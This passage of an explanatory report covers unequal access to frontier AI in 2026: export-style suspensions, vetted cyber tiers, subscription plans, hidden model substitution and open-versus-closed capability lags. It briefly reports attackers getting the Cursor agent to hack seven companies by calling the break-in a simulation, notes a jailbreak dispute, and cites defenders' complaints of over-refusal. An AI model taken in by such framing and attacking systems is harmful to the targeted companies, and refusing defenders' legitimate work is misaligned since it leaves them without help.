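Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June and gave its partners Mythos 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI attributes it to national security concerns and to a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way to bypass a model's safeguards) that adversaries might have exploited.

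Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because it was unsure how else to comply. A company can block a country fairly easily, but it would struggle to establish the nationality of everyone who uses an office account. Vetted Glasswing partners lost access along with ordinary subscribers. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval, and Fable 5 was back on sale after nearly three weeks.

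According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, OpenAI released its next flagship model to about 20 partners on 26 June, during the suspension, and the US government had approved each one by name. The public got the model on 9 July. The 13-day delay did little harm to most customers, but the government's role went beyond the preview that RUSI describes, because officials saw the model early and also decided which companies could use it first. OpenAI warned that this kind of access should not become the default.

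By November, the companies were again choosing most users themselves. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 through its verification programmes.

### Government contracts

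Governments also buy AI under contract, and much of what they buy is ordinary models hosted separately. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 so that US agencies could run its models in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their business products for $1. These deals changed where agencies could use the models and how much they paid, but did not give them more capable models.

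Separate hosting can leave an agency with weaker models than the public has. In June 2024, Anthropic made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's government marketplace, days after it had released the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public.

Some government versions have fewer restrictions. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 for US national security agencies that handle classified material. It said these models refused less often when working with such material and were better at interpreting intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. But it did not present them as generally stronger than its commercial models, and its announcement included no test scores. Because classified use is hard to observe, a stronger version could exist without the public knowing.

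Contracts can also change what a customer may do with a model. In 2024 Anthropic gave selected agencies an exception to its usage policy for foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping its bans on uses such as weapons design and domestic surveillance. RUSI describes a later dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

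The US government's clearest advantage is therefore early access, through the preview in the executive order. It can also use the restricted cybersecurity models. Red Hot Cyber lists US agencies among Glasswing's members, and OpenAI says Daybreak's users include defence and law enforcement organisations.

### The head-start argument

Anthropic and OpenAI defend these programmes by arguing that defenders should have a capability before attackers do. A new model can find flaws that attackers' current tools miss, and attackers will eventually get a model as good. Defenders who have it first can fix the flaws in the meantime, provided that vetting keeps attackers out. The case for restricting access also depends on everybody gaining more from the restriction than the excluded defenders lose.

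Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, reported on an open letter of 27 August in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others described a narrow "defenders' window". Some signatories sell the tools they were urging others to adopt, so the letter is not independent evidence about how long the window will last.

Whether a head start helps depends on how quickly defenders can use it. If defenders get a capability at time D and attackers get it at time A, a fix prevents attacks only if people can find the flaw, repair it and install the repair within A − D. If that interval is six months, a browser maker that sends out updates every few weeks would benefit a great deal, but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year might not benefit at all.

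Good evidence shows that the models find flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results. Anthropic selected this quotation for its launch, but OpenAI also reported dozens of serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox when it released GPT-6 Cyber. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders need a head start with each one.

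Fixing flaws is slower than finding them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that Patch the Planet, a project that helps the volunteers and small teams behind open-source software, had produced 1,885 findings across 65 codebases and 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 patches, about a quarter of the number of findings. Some findings were probably duplicates or false alarms, and work on others was continuing, so this does not mean that three quarters of the flaws were still open. But an accepted patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was.

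These figures support giving early access to the makers of widely used software, as Glasswing did, because one repair to a browser or an operating system can protect millions of people who never had the model. The argument is weaker for software that only one organisation uses. Apple will not find the flaws in a water company's control system or a small bank's in-house code, and nobody else outside those organisations is likely to either, so leaving them out does them more harm.

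Vetting has probably made misuse of the restricted models harder, but attackers can do damage without them. RUSI cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Mediasat reports that in August 2026 hackers used the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies by telling it that a break-in was only a simulation. Defenders therefore already face AI-assisted attacks while they wait for approval to use the restricted models. The attackers used models that anyone could buy, so these cases are not evidence that vetting fails.

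### How developers choose partners

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. This criticism applied to Anthropic much more strongly in the spring than it does now, because the company now lists the evidence each kind of applicant needs for Red Team Access, including a route for small firms that have been in business for at least a year. Meeting the requirements still does not guarantee approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides those applications too.

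OpenAI's criteria are less specific. It considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security company can probably meet the last criterion more easily than an independent researcher whose work is just as good. The first customers to receive GPT-6 Cyber need a separate approval, and OpenAI does not explain on its help page how it chooses them.

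The US government's decisions are the least open. The threshold in the executive order is classified, and Anthropic's page on Specialized Access does not describe what officials look for when they help review an application. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed threshold could reveal to an adversary what the government fears most, but that does not justify officials choosing a developer's early customers without publishing any criteria. Fairer rules would have to cover governments as well as companies.

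### Smaller defenders

When OpenAI introduced Blue and Red, many cyber defenders were complaining that frontier models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers think the limits on Blue still put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

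OpenAI's rules support that complaint. Blue members get fewer refusals than other customers from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. A researcher on Blue therefore has to choose between the newest model and a more permissive one. OpenAI offered both Blue and Red to approved individuals in its August announcement, but now accepts Red applications only from organisations.

The case against Anthropic is weaker, because Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2 and is open to individuals, who can use the model to analyse malware or check whether a reported flaw is real. But an independent researcher who needs to develop exploits can't apply for Red Team Access, however experienced they are.

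There is a security reason for excluding individuals. An organisation can check its staff's backgrounds, control their devices and take responsibility if one of them misuses the model. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members of Blue to use hardware security keys, which make their accounts harder to steal but do not stop members from misusing their own accounts. Still, the companies could accept other evidence from individuals, such as a long record of reporting flaws responsibly.

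Large searches for software flaws are expensive, even for organisations allowed to use the models. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers, cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch's figures in The Vanguard USA. A local water company with full access to GPT-6 Cyber could not afford a search on that scale, though its own systems would be much smaller.

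OpenAI has responded mainly by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, which it announced on 3 September in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It wants defenders to use this support within six months and gives priority to organisations with small security budgets, such as water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. One pilot pairs access with hands-on training for state and local defenders. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (2026) describes a pledge of over $1 billion in connection with Ukraine, but OpenAI's announcement gives $1 billion as the worldwide total.

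This is a serious answer to the problem of cost. The sum may overstate what OpenAI gives up, since a company can value credits at the price it charges customers, which may be well above its computing costs. The training may matter more than the credits for organisations with few security staff. But a small utility with subsidised Blue access still gets the standard filters on GPT-6.2 Astra, and so the same refusals, unless OpenAI also approves it for Red.

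Anthropic has put more emphasis on products such as Claude Security, which finds flaws and suggests patches. This gives customers much of the defensive benefit without letting them point the model at other people's systems. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. But Claude Security's Mythos scans are for customers on Enterprise plans, which many small organisations do not have.

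### Open-weight models and the length of the head start

A developer that refuses to sell its model to attackers gives vetted users a head start only until an open-weight model can do the same work, because attackers can download that model instead.

Open-weight models had not fully caught up with closed ones by mid-2026. RUSI says that some were approaching frontier systems on cybersecurity benchmarks, but that closed models kept an advantage in the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. It also says that an operator's skill and the software around a model matter a lot. Cheaper models are improving too, and CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about them.

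If the head start is short, developers have reason to admit defenders faster, as OpenAI itself argues when it describes the window as narrowing. A short head start also weakens the case for keeping small defenders out. The restriction protects people only while attackers lack an equivalent model, but an excluded defender is at a disadvantage for as long as the restriction lasts. Developers should therefore relax each tier as comparable models spread. OpenAI has partly done this. On the day it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every organisation on Daybreak Red.

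## What paying customers and free users get

Most people use a chat app or an API without applying for vetted access, and what they get depends mostly on what they pay. The plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell differ in which models they include, how much people can use them, how long a model reasons before answering, how much text it can take in at once and how fast it replies.

### Plans in late 2026

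Anthropic reserves its best models for its more expensive plans. Free users get the smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, but not Opus or Fable, according to Anthropic's plan table. The Pro plan costs $20 a month and adds Opus. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro subscribers can use Fable 5.2 only by paying extra for what they use, while Max subscribers, who pay $100, can use up to half of their weekly allowance on it.

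Google also varies model access by subscription tier. Free users of the Gemini app get a Flash-Lite model. Only AI Ultra subscribers, who pay at least $99.99 a month, get Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google calls its most capable reasoning model.

OpenAI's plans are harder to follow because ChatGPT has three parts: Chat, Work for longer office tasks, and Codex for programming. In Chat, free users and subscribers to Go, a paid plan below Plus, get GPT-6 Luna, while Plus and higher plans get the stronger GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). TecAdmin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest flagship, is available in Work and Codex but not in Chat. Plus subscribers who use only Chat therefore don't use the best model included in their plan.

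| Plan | Monthly US price | Strongest model | Usage | Context window (tokens) | Effort, speed and priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Unlimited text chats (announced for GPT-5.6 Luna) | 27,000 | A button for extra reasoning |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 at launch in 2023 | GPT-6.2 Astra in Work and Codex | About 5–45 GPT-6 Astra messages per five hours | 54,000, or 256,000 with reasoning | Choice of effort levels |
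| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | As Plus, with GPT-6 Astra in Chat as well | No five-hour limit in Work and Codex | 128,000, or 400,000 with reasoning | Fastest Astra service at $500 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Negotiated | Astra, if an administrator allows it | Almost unlimited messages to basic models | 128,000, or 256,000 with reasoning | Choice of effort levels |
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet | Limited | Up to 1 million, depending on the model | No priority |
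| Claude Pro | $20 | Opus, with Fable 5.2 at extra cost | Standard paid limit | Same | No priority |
| Claude Max and Ultra | $100 for Max | Fable 5.2 | 5 times Pro's weekly limit on Max, 10 times on Ultra | Same | Priority at busy times |
| Claude Enterprise | Usage billed at API rates | Fable 5.2 | As much as the customer pays for | Same | Priority at busy times |
| Gemini free | $0 | Flash-Lite | Standard limit | 32,000 | First to face cuts at busy times |
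| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Flash | 2 times free | 128,000 | First to face cuts at busy times |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Gemini 4 Neon | 4 times free | 1 million | Extended thinking uses the limit faster |
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 20 or 80 times free | 1 million | Extended thinking uses the limit faster |

The ChatGPT context window figures are from September and come from AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026). The Gemini figures are from April and May, so Google may have changed the limits since. Google also sells Gemini Enterprise, which starts at $21 a seat for small businesses and $30 a seat for larger ones.

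Employees of a large company could easily have a weaker model at work than on a personal subscription. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, GPT-6 Astra was off by default for Enterprise customers at launch. Fable 5.2 is also off on Claude's Enterprise plans until an administrator enables it or a week passes. Companies mainly pay for security controls and a much larger volume of use.

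### Caps, effort, routing and speed

Google used to limit its subscribers by number of prompts. In April 2026, Google AI Plus subscribers could send 30 prompts a day to the company's best widely available model, AI Pro subscribers 100, and AI Ultra subscribers 500. In May, Google began limiting computation instead, on the grounds that requests for video or code use much more of it than short written questions, according to 9to5Google (2026). The allowance now refills every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit.

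OpenAI works in much the same way. According to its *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, a Plus subscriber can send roughly 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Luna's limit is about 70 times as high, so people who need many answers have a reason to choose it even when they could use Astra.

A cap can also create a model gap, depending on what happens when the user reaches it. Under Google's April rules, users who ran out of Pro prompts could continue the same conversation with Fast, a weaker model. Claude subscribers who have used up their Fable share can switch to another Claude model or pay for more. At OpenAI, switching to a smaller model does not restore a shared allowance, so the subscriber has to wait or pay.

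Reasoning effort is a compute setting that controls how many intermediate steps a reasoning model can write before it answers. Higher settings allow more steps, which use more tokens. In ChatGPT Business, choosing Pro from the effort menu also switches the model. Pro uses GPT-6 Astra, while every level below it, from Instant to Extra High, uses GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. A Standard seat includes 15 Pro messages a month, and a Premium seat includes 50 a week, about 14 times as many.

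OpenAI warns that more effort does not always give a better result, and that Astra on low effort can outperform Sol on high. So for some tasks, a customer cannot make up for the weaker model by raising its effort setting.

With automatic routing, software instead of the user decides which model answers each request, or how much reasoning it uses. This saves computation because most questions are easy, but a hard question that looks easy gets a quick, poor answer. Routing a request to a smaller model creates a model gap, while only shortening the reasoning creates a compute gap.

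Routing can also give people more reasoning than they would have chosen. After OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. ChatGPT Business can still add reasoning when a user has selected Instant. This may use up the user's reasoning allowance, but users can switch it off.

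When chips are busy, some companies serve paying subscribers first. Anthropic gives priority to Max subscribers and above, and Google said in April that it might restrict people without a Pro or Ultra plan first. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists a $500 plan that includes Ultrafast, a faster service for Astra. Ultrafast uses up the plan's allowance at eight times the normal rate, so a subscriber who used only Ultrafast would get about an eighth as much work done before having to buy credits. Like other differences in speed, these are compute gaps.

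The context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, is harder to classify because a small window is a compute gap that becomes a model gap on some tasks. In June a free ChatGPT user could enter only about 12 pages, because instructions and the model's reply take up part of the 27,000-token window. A million tokens can hold up to 1,500 pages. A small window doesn't matter for a short question. But if the task is to find two clauses that contradict each other in a 300-page contract, the free user's model may never fit both clauses in its window at once, and it will do worse than the same model with a larger window.

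### What a budget buys

The price per token makes it possible to compare budgets. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a task uses three input tokens for every output token, the average price of a million tokens is:

(3 × $8 + 1 × $40) / 4 = $16

| Budget | Tokens at the average price | Of which output |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1.25 million | About 310,000 |
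| $200 | 12.5 million | About 3.1 million |
| $1 million | 62.5 billion | About 15.6 billion |

The company with $1 million gets 50,000 times as many tokens as the person with $20, from exactly the same model.

The average depends on how people use the model. Customers who can wait for Anthropic to process their requests in batches pay half price, which brings the average down to $8. Anthropic also charges only $0.20 per million tokens for input that it has stored from an earlier request, so an agent that rereads the same files at every step can save a lot. If all of the agent's input were stored, the average would be about $10.

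Subscriptions do not follow these rates. Anthropic's Max plan costs $100 a month and includes $100 a month in API credits on top of its other benefits. Leicht describes developers as subsidising their consumer plans, but nobody outside the companies can calculate the subsidy, because the list price includes a profit margin and many subscribers use much less than their limit.

The list rate matters most to people who want more than their plan includes. A Claude Pro subscriber who wants Fable 5.2 pays for it by the token, so another $20 buys roughly the 1.25 million tokens in the table. Anthropic offers incentives to large customers who commit to spending a certain amount, so $1 million probably buys them more than 62.5 billion tokens.

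### Why the best model stays expensive

The price of a given level of capability falls partly because developers learn to train smaller models that perform as well as last year's large ones, often by using the large models' outputs. It also falls because newer chips do more work for the same money and more companies can offer that capability, so they compete on price. But the newest frontier model has few substitutes, is often large, and runs on its developer's limited number of chips. For these reasons, Leicht argued in May 2026 that efficiency gains will not make the frontier itself cheap.

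OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By 29 September it was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as having "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and professional work, at a fifth of Astra's price. If that description is accurate, customers willing to use a slightly less capable model for that work could save 80% less than four weeks after Astra's release.

OpenAI cut Astra's list price by 20% between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and Anthropic made the same cut with Fable 5.2. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, a test of professional work, with 22% fewer output tokens. Together, the lower price and the fewer tokens would cut the output cost of the same tasks by about 38%. The test is OpenAI's own, and customers' tasks may differ, but the result suggests that a frontier model can become both better and cheaper.

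Free users have gained too. OpenAI gave them unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Improves GPT-5.6 Sol And Gives Free Users Unlimited GPT-5.6 Luna*. It later moved them to GPT-6 Luna. Google lets programmers use Gemini 4 Hydrogen free through its API, within limits, and in return uses their data to improve its products. Google reports that Hydrogen scores 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of command-line work, against 18.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, released two months earlier. Free models are only weak evidence against Leicht's argument, though, because it is consistent with cheap models below the frontier.

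Other changes in 2026 raised prices or reduced access. Google set the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon to double on 1 December, at the end of an introductory offer. In July, Anthropic stopped including Fable 5 in the $20 plan and gave those subscribers a one-time credit of $100. It acknowledged that demand for Fable had been hard to manage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

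The list prices of the best models fell in 2026, contrary to what Leicht expected, but a shortage of chips still affected who could use them cheaply. Developers can ration a model without raising its list price by moving it to a more expensive plan or reducing the usage allowance. They can reverse this when capacity improves, as OpenAI did in October when it doubled the Work and Codex allowance on its $100 and $500 plans.

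### Knowing which model is answering

These comparisons all assume that customers get the model they chose. In a chat app, the name on the menu may not identify a specific model. OpenAI tells Enterprise customers that the model behind "Instant" can change as newer ones come out. API customers can request a particular version, but the provider may redirect the request. Google, for example, announced that it planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. The newer model may well be better, but a program written and tested for 2.5 Pro would get its answers from a different model.

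Users cannot reliably find out which model they have by asking it, because it can give the wrong name. The quality of the answers doesn't help much either, since people often fail to notice when they have a weaker model.

Some substitutions have been accidental. On GPT-5's first day, the router failed for several hours, and Altman said the model had seemed "way dumber" as a result. In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one request misrouted.

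Many customers suspected that Anthropic was reducing quality to save money. The company denied this in a public account of the bugs, saying it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its explanation is detailed and plausible, but outsiders could not check it. Anthropic also admitted that its own tests had missed the problem, so a provider may not know that its customers are getting worse answers.

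Other substitutions were deliberate. In September 2025, people who had selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT found that a different model was answering some of their emotional messages. Nick Turley explained that ChatGPT was switching models for individual messages on sensitive topics and would name the model if asked. OpenAI had announced the plan a few weeks earlier, but users who missed the announcement had little reason to ask. Anthropic's abandoned plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers would have been even harder to detect.

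*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, describes a statistical test for whether a commercial service is running the model it claims to offer. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and measures how much the two sets differ. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the service is running something else. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected the typical alteration 77% of the time. When the researchers applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights.

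A mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated. A provider might have compressed the model to make it cheaper to run, which can do little harm, or used different software settings. The larger limitation is that the test requires a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Fable 5.2. Customers can still compare a closed model's answers from month to month, but this can only show that something has changed.

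A change in a model's answers is easy to misread. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The earlier version had nearly always answered "prime" and the later one "not prime", so the result was not evidence that the model had become worse at mathematics.

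To avoid detection, a provider could substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction p of requests. The difference between its answers and the advertised model's then shrinks in proportion to p, and the number of answers needed to detect the substitution grows roughly as 1/p². Catching a substitution in one request out of ten takes about 100 times as many answers as catching a complete one. Will Cai and colleagues confirmed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests using only a model's text perform poorly against such tactics. The probabilities a model assigns to each token give stronger evidence, but many providers do not reveal them. They also consider secure chips that can certify which model they are running. Customers could then check the certificate instead of the answers, but only if the provider agreed to install the chips and publish an identifier for each model.

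## How large the gap is

Researchers measure the gap between two models in months of lag, in points on a capability index, or as the ratio of the task lengths they can complete. Converting one measure into another requires assuming how fast AI is improving.

### Months, points and task lengths

Access lag is the time between one group getting a given level of capability and another group getting it. If paying customers could use a model in January, and people who run open-weight models had to wait until May for an equally strong one, the lag was four months.

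The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023, and GPT-5.5 about 158 in April 2026. A point means little by itself, so Epoch explains the size of a gap by comparing it to a similar gap between two familiar models.

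The third measure compares models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. If one model has a horizon of eight hours and another has four, the ratio is 2.

Suppose that horizons double every d months. A lag of L months then corresponds to this ratio:

ratio = 2^(L/d)

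With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lag means a factor of 2 and a six-month lag about 2.8. The result is sensitive to the doubling time, especially for long lags:

| Lag | Horizons double every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 months | 10.1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

Lags add across tiers and ratios multiply. If vetted users are two months ahead of paying customers, and paying customers are four months ahead of open-weight users, then vetted users are six months ahead of open-weight users. The corresponding ratios are 1.4 and 2, which multiply to 2.8, the ratio for a six-month lag.

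Dividing a gap in points by the rate at which the best score rises gives the gap in months. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 eight and a half months later, so the best score rose by about a point a month. At that rate, a gap of 8 points should equal about eight months. Epoch's own estimate for open-weight models shows why this conversion can be wrong.

### Open-weight models

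Epoch compared the best open-weight model with the best closed one on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average the open model was 8 points behind (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), but it lagged by only four months.

The lag is short partly because Epoch uses a loose standard for catching up. It re-estimates the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, which is closer to what most people mean by catching up, the average lag rose to six months.

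The size of the gap also depends on the date it is measured from, because the frontier advances in jumps. Epoch counts from the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026. That was higher than GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. The gap is closer to eight months if measured from when closed models first got near Kimi's level, and about five months if measured from when they passed it. Epoch's 5% rule can shorten the five-month figure further.

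Epoch says its estimate may be too low for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and the index leaves out models without enough public results, which can include a closed developer's best model.

The lag may have grown since 2025, but the evidence is unclear. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged three months and about 7 points since January 2023. Point figures from different dates are hard to compare because Epoch recalculates the whole scale as new results come in. In 2025 it described 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but its 2026 table puts those two models less than 3 points apart.

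A 2026 analysis on LessWrong compared open and closed models on 17 separate benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download.

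The most likely explanation for the difference is that open-weight developers tune their models for public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. A model can then score well on familiar questions but do worse on new ones. If so, the figure from private tests is the better guide to unfamiliar work. The researchers suspect that the lag on real tasks is even longer, because large closed developers get more feedback from business customers, but they call this speculation.

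Other causes could make the private figure too high. Some testers run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions may perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI has had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its models' scores. All the tests that the researchers class as reasoning are also private, so the kind of task may account for some of the difference.

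The LessWrong method can only measure gaps that open models have already closed. If a closed model crossed a threshold a year ago and no open model has crossed it since, that threshold adds nothing to the average. The analysis estimates how old the capabilities of today's open models are, but cannot predict how long today's closed models will stay ahead.

It found that the lag had been growing since January 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning-model era, which began in September 2024. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and another open model passed GPT-5.2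 after six months.

These findings are compatible, because SemiAnalysis measures the time until an open model matches the closed model that began the era, even if closed developers have released better ones since. Kimi K2.6 also scores above Opus 4.5 on Epoch's index, but at release it was 6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the researchers chose where each one began.

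By 21 August, less than three months after Fable 5 came out, Cloutier and colleagues thought a newer open model, Kimi K3, might outscore it on their tests. The spring estimates may therefore already be out of date. The team still preferred Fable for their own daily work, which is a small piece of evidence that public benchmarks overstate how capable open models are.

### Release delays in Europe

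Customers can also get models later because of where they live. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It checked whether each model reached Europe at the same time as the United States. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

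Most of these models were not the best available. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the ECI. The EU waited once, for Claude 3 Opus, which reached Anthropic's web app there 71 days late, though European programmers could use it through the API from the first day. Meta had the highest rate of delays, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mainly data protection law, but finds no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any of them. Its data end before the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, so they don't cover the effects of enforcement.

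In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that arrived late in either place. The exceptions were models that developers gave only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access more than European regulation does, and the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports this.

### Internal models

No public data series tracks how far a developer's internal models are ahead of its released ones. Outsiders cannot test the internal models, and developers seldom publish enough results for an index. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, without a score.

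The dates when each group got access provide some indirect evidence of the gap. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos six weeks before its partners got Mythos Preview and 105 days, or about three and a half months, before the public got Fable 5. If horizons double every four months, they would grow by a factor of about 1.8 over those 105 days. But Anthropic may have had something better than Mythos by June, in which case the public was still waiting for an equivalent of its newest model.

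Cloutier and colleagues instead measure the lag from the end of training. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume Mythos finished training in mid-February, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5. On these figures, the public waited about half as long in 2026 as in 2023, although the mid-February date is a guess. The lag for GPT-6 Astra was at least a month, since OpenAI was using it internally by the start of August.

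*Model access for third-parties* forecasts that public models will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months, though Nardo presents this as a personal guess. The Mythos dates fall within that range, but they cannot confirm it for models that developers never release, such as those behind some of the recent mathematical results.

OpenAI has come closest to publishing a measurement. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which appeared on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart of how well the company's models predict text they have not seen. The measure is log-perplexity, the average surprise at each token:

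log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and 0.8 means 45%. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wrote that the company's run of mathematical results began after it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76.

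The chart includes a model that the public does not have. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads it as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and then a further gap to the next internal model. This is better evidence than unnamed employees' impressions because it compares an internal model and a released one on the same scale.

Nobody can reliably convert a difference in log-perplexity into months or points. Mowshowitz notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the two are about 28 ECI points apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity does not measure those gains. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists this among the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledged. Pachocki also expects smaller improvements in the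 score to bring larger gains in capability as models approach the best possible prediction, so even a small gap on the chart could be important.

The data have other limits. The test set is a fixed collection of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and no other developer has published comparable figures. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible.

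### How a constant lag becomes a growing gap

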